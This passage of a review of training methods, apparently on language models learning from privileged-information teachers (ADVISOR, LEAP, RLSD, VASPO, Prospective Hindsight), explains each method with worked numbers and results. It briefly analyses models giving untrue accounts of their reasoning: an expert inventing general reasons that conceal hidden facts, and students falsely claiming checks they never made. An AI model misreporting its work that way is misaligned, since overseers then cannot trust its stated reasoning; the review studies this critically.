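The method that found the safe door in Poisoned Doors is ADVISOR, short for "Adaptive Insubordination". Weihs and colleagues designed it to mix imitation with reinforcement learning in proportions that change from one situation to the next:

1. An extra output of the student's network, the auxiliary policy, learns by imitation alone. It sees only what the student sees, so it approaches the teacher's average behaviour.
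2. In each situation, the method computes the KL divergence d between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy, using natural logarithms.
3. The student minimises the average of w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement loss), where w = e^(−αd) and α is a constant.

If the teacher always picks a single action, w equals the auxiliary policy's probability for that action, raised to the power α. Suppose α is 4. In front of the closed doors, the auxiliary policy gives the good door a probability of 1/3, so w is 1/81 and the student learns almost entirely from rewards. In the Lighthouse corridor, w is 1/16 until one end comes into view. After that, the teacher's choice is predictable and w rises to 1.

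The formula also changes what the student imitates when some choices are more common than others. In the earlier example, where the three substitutions were right 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, a student trained by plain imitation was right in 66% of cases. With ADVISOR, w is 0.41 when the first substitution is right and 0.0001 when either of the others is. The imitation loss then pushes the student to open with the first substitution nearly every time, which is right in 80% of cases.

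In the simulated homes, ADVISOR reached 88.2% of destinations when the student had the coordinates, about nine points more than reinforcement learning. When the student had to search for an object, ADVISOR succeeded in 29.9% of cases, compared with 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reinforcement learning. So it avoided most of the harm that imitation did to searching. It also learned faster than reinforcement learning, with 22.7% success against 11.1% after a tenth of the training. Weihs and colleagues also scored how direct the successful routes were, which comes closer to measuring search than the success rate does.

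ADVISOR needs a reward as well as a teacher, and the student must learn by trial and error wherever w is small. Weihs and colleagues tested it mainly on navigation and say that language applications need further work.

A student can also infer what the expert wants instead of copying its actions. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a tiger behind one door and gold behind another. The reward is −100 for meeting the tiger, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for listening at the doors. If listening always reveals the tiger, a sensible player listens first and scores 9. The expert already knows where the gold is, so it never listens. A student that copies the expert opens a door at random and scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average.

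Vuorio and colleagues' method infers from the demonstrations that the expert seeks gold and avoids tigers, then plans for a player who doesn't know which door is which. They report that their agents explored when they lacked the expert's knowledge and behaved like the expert when they had it. But the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, so the designers have to estimate it. If they put it at 60, the planner would open a door at random, because listening first would earn −50. The method also requires a simulator and a list of features from which to build the reward.

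### Choosing what the teacher sees

Full solutions can damage reasoning models, so several groups have tried showing the teacher less. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, trained three Qwen3 models by on-policy self-distillation on the same 29,434 math problems and varied only the teacher's prompt. A large model rewrote each solution as three kinds of hint: a named strategy, a framing of the problem that doesn't depend on any method, and the problem's category. The table gives each student's best scores on three contests, averaged:

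| What the teacher saw | Average tokens | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The hints did slightly better than full solutions for the two larger students but not for the smallest. Over three training runs, the framing and category hints kept an average advantage of 0.25 to 0.96 points for those two students. Tian and colleagues didn't train a student whose teacher had no hint at all. Their teacher was in reasoning mode while the student wrote with it off, and the AMPLE-MATH experiments showed that this difference alone can produce most of the gain. An 18-token category hint may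 therefore have worked mainly because it did little harm.

Shorter hints aren't necessarily safer. If only one of three substitutions works, a strategy hint that names it gives the student the information it lacks and leaves out only routine algebra it could have done anyway. The student can infer a category such as "polynomial equations" from the question, so it can learn to reproduce advice based on that category. The strategy hint gave the smallest student its worst result and the largest student its best. Perhaps the larger student could more often work out the strategy for itself, but these are single runs.

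Tian and colleagues looked for signs of search by having a model judge how often the students backtracked and corrected themselves on AIME 2024. Students taught using the best hint backtracked more than those taught using the full solution at 1.7 billion parameters, but less at the two larger sizes. The better scores therefore didn't come from a general increase in visible searching.

A critique of the student's own attempt is more targeted than a reference solution. In an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that Robert and Qader review, a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the incorrect ones in the student's style. Students whose teacher had this critique scored 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher had the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than those trained with reinforcement learning. The critique changed the teacher's advice only where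 the reasoning had failed, while the reference solution changed it at every token, including correct ones. The method requires a reliable critic, and it doesn't remove the imitation gap at a fork. If the critic replaces the wrong substitution with the right one, the student still has no way to know why.

Results for the bare answer conflict. Kaur and colleagues found it less harmful than a full solution for reasoning models. Tian and colleagues found the two about equal for their larger students, but the bare answer was 1.8 points worse for their smallest. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a larger model taught a smaller one. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the student scored 59.5% when the teacher had the answer, 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, and 71.3% when the teacher had step-by-step hints without the calculations.

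A bare answer can be safer partly because it doesn't tie the teacher to one method. But it doesn't help a weak teacher find a method, so the teacher may favour whatever text leads quickly to the answer.

Two other methods in the review try to filter the teacher's advice. AR-OPD starts from a teacher that has seen only the first half of the reasoning, and adds 60% of the difference between its probabilities and those of a fully informed teacher. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the first teacher and 0.9 under the fully informed one, the student's target is 0.62. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. Purified OPSD shows a second teacher the answer without the problem to estimate which advice comes from the answer alone, then removes that advice. With this method, the student's use of uncertainty markers stayed stable. Both results measure behaviour, not just accuracy, but stable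 markers are weak evidence that the student is searching for the answer.

### Experts who use what they know without revealing it

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, leave the expert fully informed but change what it demonstrates. In their method, LEAP, a student language model acts in an environment and writes a reason for each action. When an attempt fails, an expert with hidden information rewrites the reasons and actions. The expert is prompted to use this information without revealing it. The student then trains on the corrected steps and tries again.

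One of the environments is ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. In one game the student has to find a mobile phone and looks through the drawers one by one. The expert knows that the phone is on desk 1, but writes only that phones are often on desks, so desks are a better place to start than drawers.

Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off as a lower limit on what the student can achieve:

student's reward ≥ expert's reward − H(ε + γ).

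Both rewards are averages per step. H is the most reward the expert can lose from one mistake, ε measures how far the expert's choices lie from those of the best policy without the hidden information, and γ is the remaining training error. Suppose H is 2 and γ is 0. An expert that earns 0.9 per step with ε = 0.3 guarantees the student only 0.3. A more restrained expert that earns 0.7 with ε = 0.05 guarantees 0.6.

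The experiment compared five versions of the expert's prompt, each allowing more use of the hidden information than the last. The student started at 65.7% success. After one round, it scored 73.1% with the most restrained expert, 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most revealing one. The most revealing expert chose correct actions but gave reasons that cited facts the student couldn't know.

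With the standard prompt, the average number of actions also fell from 18.6 to 11.9 in one round. Part of this drop comes from fewer failures, since a failed game normally runs to the 30-action limit. But Choudhury and Sodhi also show the trained student looking for a watch on side tables and dressers instead of going through the shelves in order. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that a student of an informed expert learned to search better.

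The instruction to hide the information closely resembles instructions that Peng and colleagues found ineffective for written reasoning, where planning with a skeleton worked better. It may work here because the hidden facts follow a pattern. If phones are on desks in most games, then corrections from many games teach the student where phones usually are, and the student can see in the game whether each guess was right. But the expert writes its reason after seeing the location, so if a phone is in the fridge, it has to invent a general reason for looking there. The success rate doesn't measure whether such reasons are true.

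LEAP therefore makes the student depend less on information it lacks, though that information still influences the expert's choices. It also takes a lot of computation, because each round needs complete new attempts and long corrections. A stronger expert wasn't essential in ALFWorld, where an 8-billion-parameter model with access to the hidden information taught itself and reached 91.8%, the same score it had reached with GPT-4o as the expert.

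### Letting correctness set the direction

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the answer only to grade the student's finished attempts, so the student has no informed text to copy. But every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing. RLSD, the alternative that Yang and colleagues propose to on-policy self-distillation, uses an informed teacher to distribute this credit:

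1. Each of the student's attempts gets a score A relative to the average, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. A copy of the model with the final answer in its prompt gives each token yₜ a probability P_T(yₜ), and the student gives it P_S(yₜ).
3. The token's weight wₜ is P_T(yₜ)/P_S(yₜ) if A is positive and P_S(yₜ)/P_T(yₜ) if A is negative. It may not go below 0.8 or above 1.2.
4. The token's credit is Aₜ = A × [(1 − λ) + λwₜ]. The constant λ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 training steps.

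In the earlier example, the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.3 and the informed teacher gives it 0.05. If the attempt succeeded with a score of +1, RLSD raises the ratio of 1/6 to the lower limit of 0.8 and gives "Wait" a credit of +0.9. If the attempt failed with a score of −1, the credit is −1.1. The teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10%, and it has no influence after step 50.

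Yang and colleagues tested RLSD on five benchmarks of questions about images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, later ran it on two text models and six math benchmarks, using a different form of reinforcement learning for comparison. The benchmarks differ, so the scores are comparable only within a column:

| Training | Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Wu and colleagues, OLMo3-7B |
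|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 49.8% | 29.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 52.5% | 34.8% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| RLSD | 56.2% | 50.9% | 32.5% |

RLSD avoided the large losses that self-distillation caused in the second and third columns, but it clearly outperformed reinforcement learning only in the original experiment. This is unsurprising, because RLSD becomes reinforcement learning after 50 steps.

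Yang and colleagues go too far when they argue that RLSD can't leak privileged information because the answer never changes the sign of a token's credit. A training update adds up the effects of many tokens, so changing their relative sizes can change the direction of the total. The 10% limit makes the answer's influence small but not zero. The leakage counts they plot are for variants of self-distillation, not RLSD.

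They also report that RLSD kept the model's next-token choices more varied than reinforcement learning did, but this doesn't establish that the model tried more approaches. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which a self-distilled model had more varied next tokens than one trained by reinforcement learning but solved problems in fewer distinct ways. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

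RLSD largely removes the reward for matching an informed demonstrator. However, a false "I have checked this" still receives positive credit if the attempt succeeds.

The known answer can also improve the grading. In VASPO, a separate model called the critic receives the reference solution and the student's unfinished attempt, and estimates the chance that the student will succeed without help. The attempt's credit at that point is the actual result minus this estimate. If the critic estimates 0.25 and the attempt succeeds, the credit is 0.75.

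In principle, the critic's knowledge doesn't bias what the student learns. As in the earlier three-door example, the updates for the different choices cancel on average if every choice earns the same reward. So subtracting an estimate from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, as long as the estimate is the same whichever door the student picks, even if it depends on where the prize is. This holds only approximately in VASPO because the critic trains on the same attempts before scoring them.

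With this critic alone, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.7% on four math benchmarks, against 53.5% with an uninformed critic. Weighting tokens with an informed teacher as well, as in RLSD, raised the average to 56.3%. When both the critic and the teacher were given only the final answer, it fell to 54.6%. A critic judges unfinished work, and a worked solution probably gives it more to compare that work with. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the critic's predictions, but not search. The method's main drawback is that it requires training and running a second model.

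Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, use a wrong solution to cancel the change in style. One teacher sees a correct solution and another sees an incorrect one, and each token's credit is

½ log₂(P₊/P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the two teachers' probabilities for it. If both teachers give "Wait" a probability of 0.01, the credit is zero, even though the student would have written it far more often. If they give a number in the calculation probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15, its credit is 1 bit. Training only to move away from a teacher made responses grow until they ran out of space. With both teachers, accuracy on math benchmarks improved and response length stayed under control.

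This removes much of the pressure against hesitation but not the dependence on hidden information. When the student chooses among three substitutions, the teachers' disagreement still comes from a solution the student hasn't seen. Baumann and colleagues tracked accuracy and length, which can't show whether the student tests its choice.

### Starting partway through a solution

When a student fails every attempt at a problem, one remedy is to put the beginning of a known solution in its own prompt and let it finish the rest. The student then sees the information it builds on and is rewarded for reaching the answer.

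Suppose a problem requires six choices in a row, each with four options that look equally good. A student that guesses will solve it once in 4,096 attempts on average. If the prompt supplies the first five choices, the student will succeed about once in four attempts. After it has learned the last choice, the developer can withhold the fifth as well, and the chance of success is again about one in four. If the developer continues back to the first choice, reaching a first success at all six stages takes about 24 attempts on average, plus the training needed to learn each choice reliably.

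Robert and Qader describe several versions of this method. R3 moves the starting point back until the student solves the whole problem alone. Prefix-RFT shortens the supplied part during training, and AdaBack adjusts it for each problem, giving more help where the student fails. UFT adds a theoretical argument that a weak model without initial help takes exponentially long to find a good solution. All of these versions need complete solutions that developers can divide into useful steps.

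This can fail on the windmill proof. If the prompt already contains the halving line, the student practises finishing the proof but never has to find its key idea. When the developer later withholds the line, the student has to make one very large step, and its earlier successes may not help much.

The method also becomes imitation again if training rewards the student for reproducing the supplied opening steps. To avoid this, the developer can exclude those steps from the loss and test the student on new problems without supplying any steps. High accuracy on the training problems wouldn't show that the student can solve problems unaided, because it could have memorised the opening steps it saw in earlier stages.

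### Predicting the outcome before seeing it

A student could also state what it expects before it learns the result. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model after each attempt, before any feedback, to predict whether the attempt succeeded. They repeat the question several times and take the majority answer. If the prediction is wrong, they multiply that attempt's training loss by 1 + α, where α is normally 1. Attempts whose outcome the model predicted correctly keep their ordinary weight.

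They measured overconfidence as the share of failures among the attempts that the model had expected to succeed. The base method was SDPO, and a control gave extra weight to attempts chosen at random:

| Training | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfidence, start to end | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: overconfidence, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 63.0% | 75% to 34% | 57.7% | 78% to 41% |
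| SDPO with random extra weight | 65.4% | 74% to 33% | 58.2% | 77% to 36% |
| SDPO with Prospective Hindsight | 64.0% | 73% to 24% | 58.2% | 77% to 34% |

Using the predictions reduced overconfidence on science questions much more than random weights did. The difference on tool use was small, and accuracy was no better than with random weights on either task. Giving extra weight to all failures, without using any predictions, reduced overconfidence on the science questions almost as much, to 25%.

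The method weakens the assumption that nothing penalises an unsupported step, since a confident failure counts double. But it can reward luck. Suppose a student trained by reinforcement learning picks one of three substitutions at random and correctly predicts that it will probably fail. If it happens to succeed, the success counts double because the prediction was wrong, while the failures it predicted keep their ordinary weight. Training therefore reinforces guessing more because the student's doubt was honest.

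When the method is built on SDPO, a surprising attempt instead increases the pressure on the student to match an informed teacher, so the imitation gap remains. The method also needs a few more model calls per attempt. The prediction comes from a separate prompt, and the loss doesn't compare it with what the student wrote, so a student could predict its failures accurately and still falsely claim in its reasoning that it had tried all three substitutions. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model judges its attempts, which is useful for deciding when to trust it, but didn't test whether its accounts of those attempts were true.
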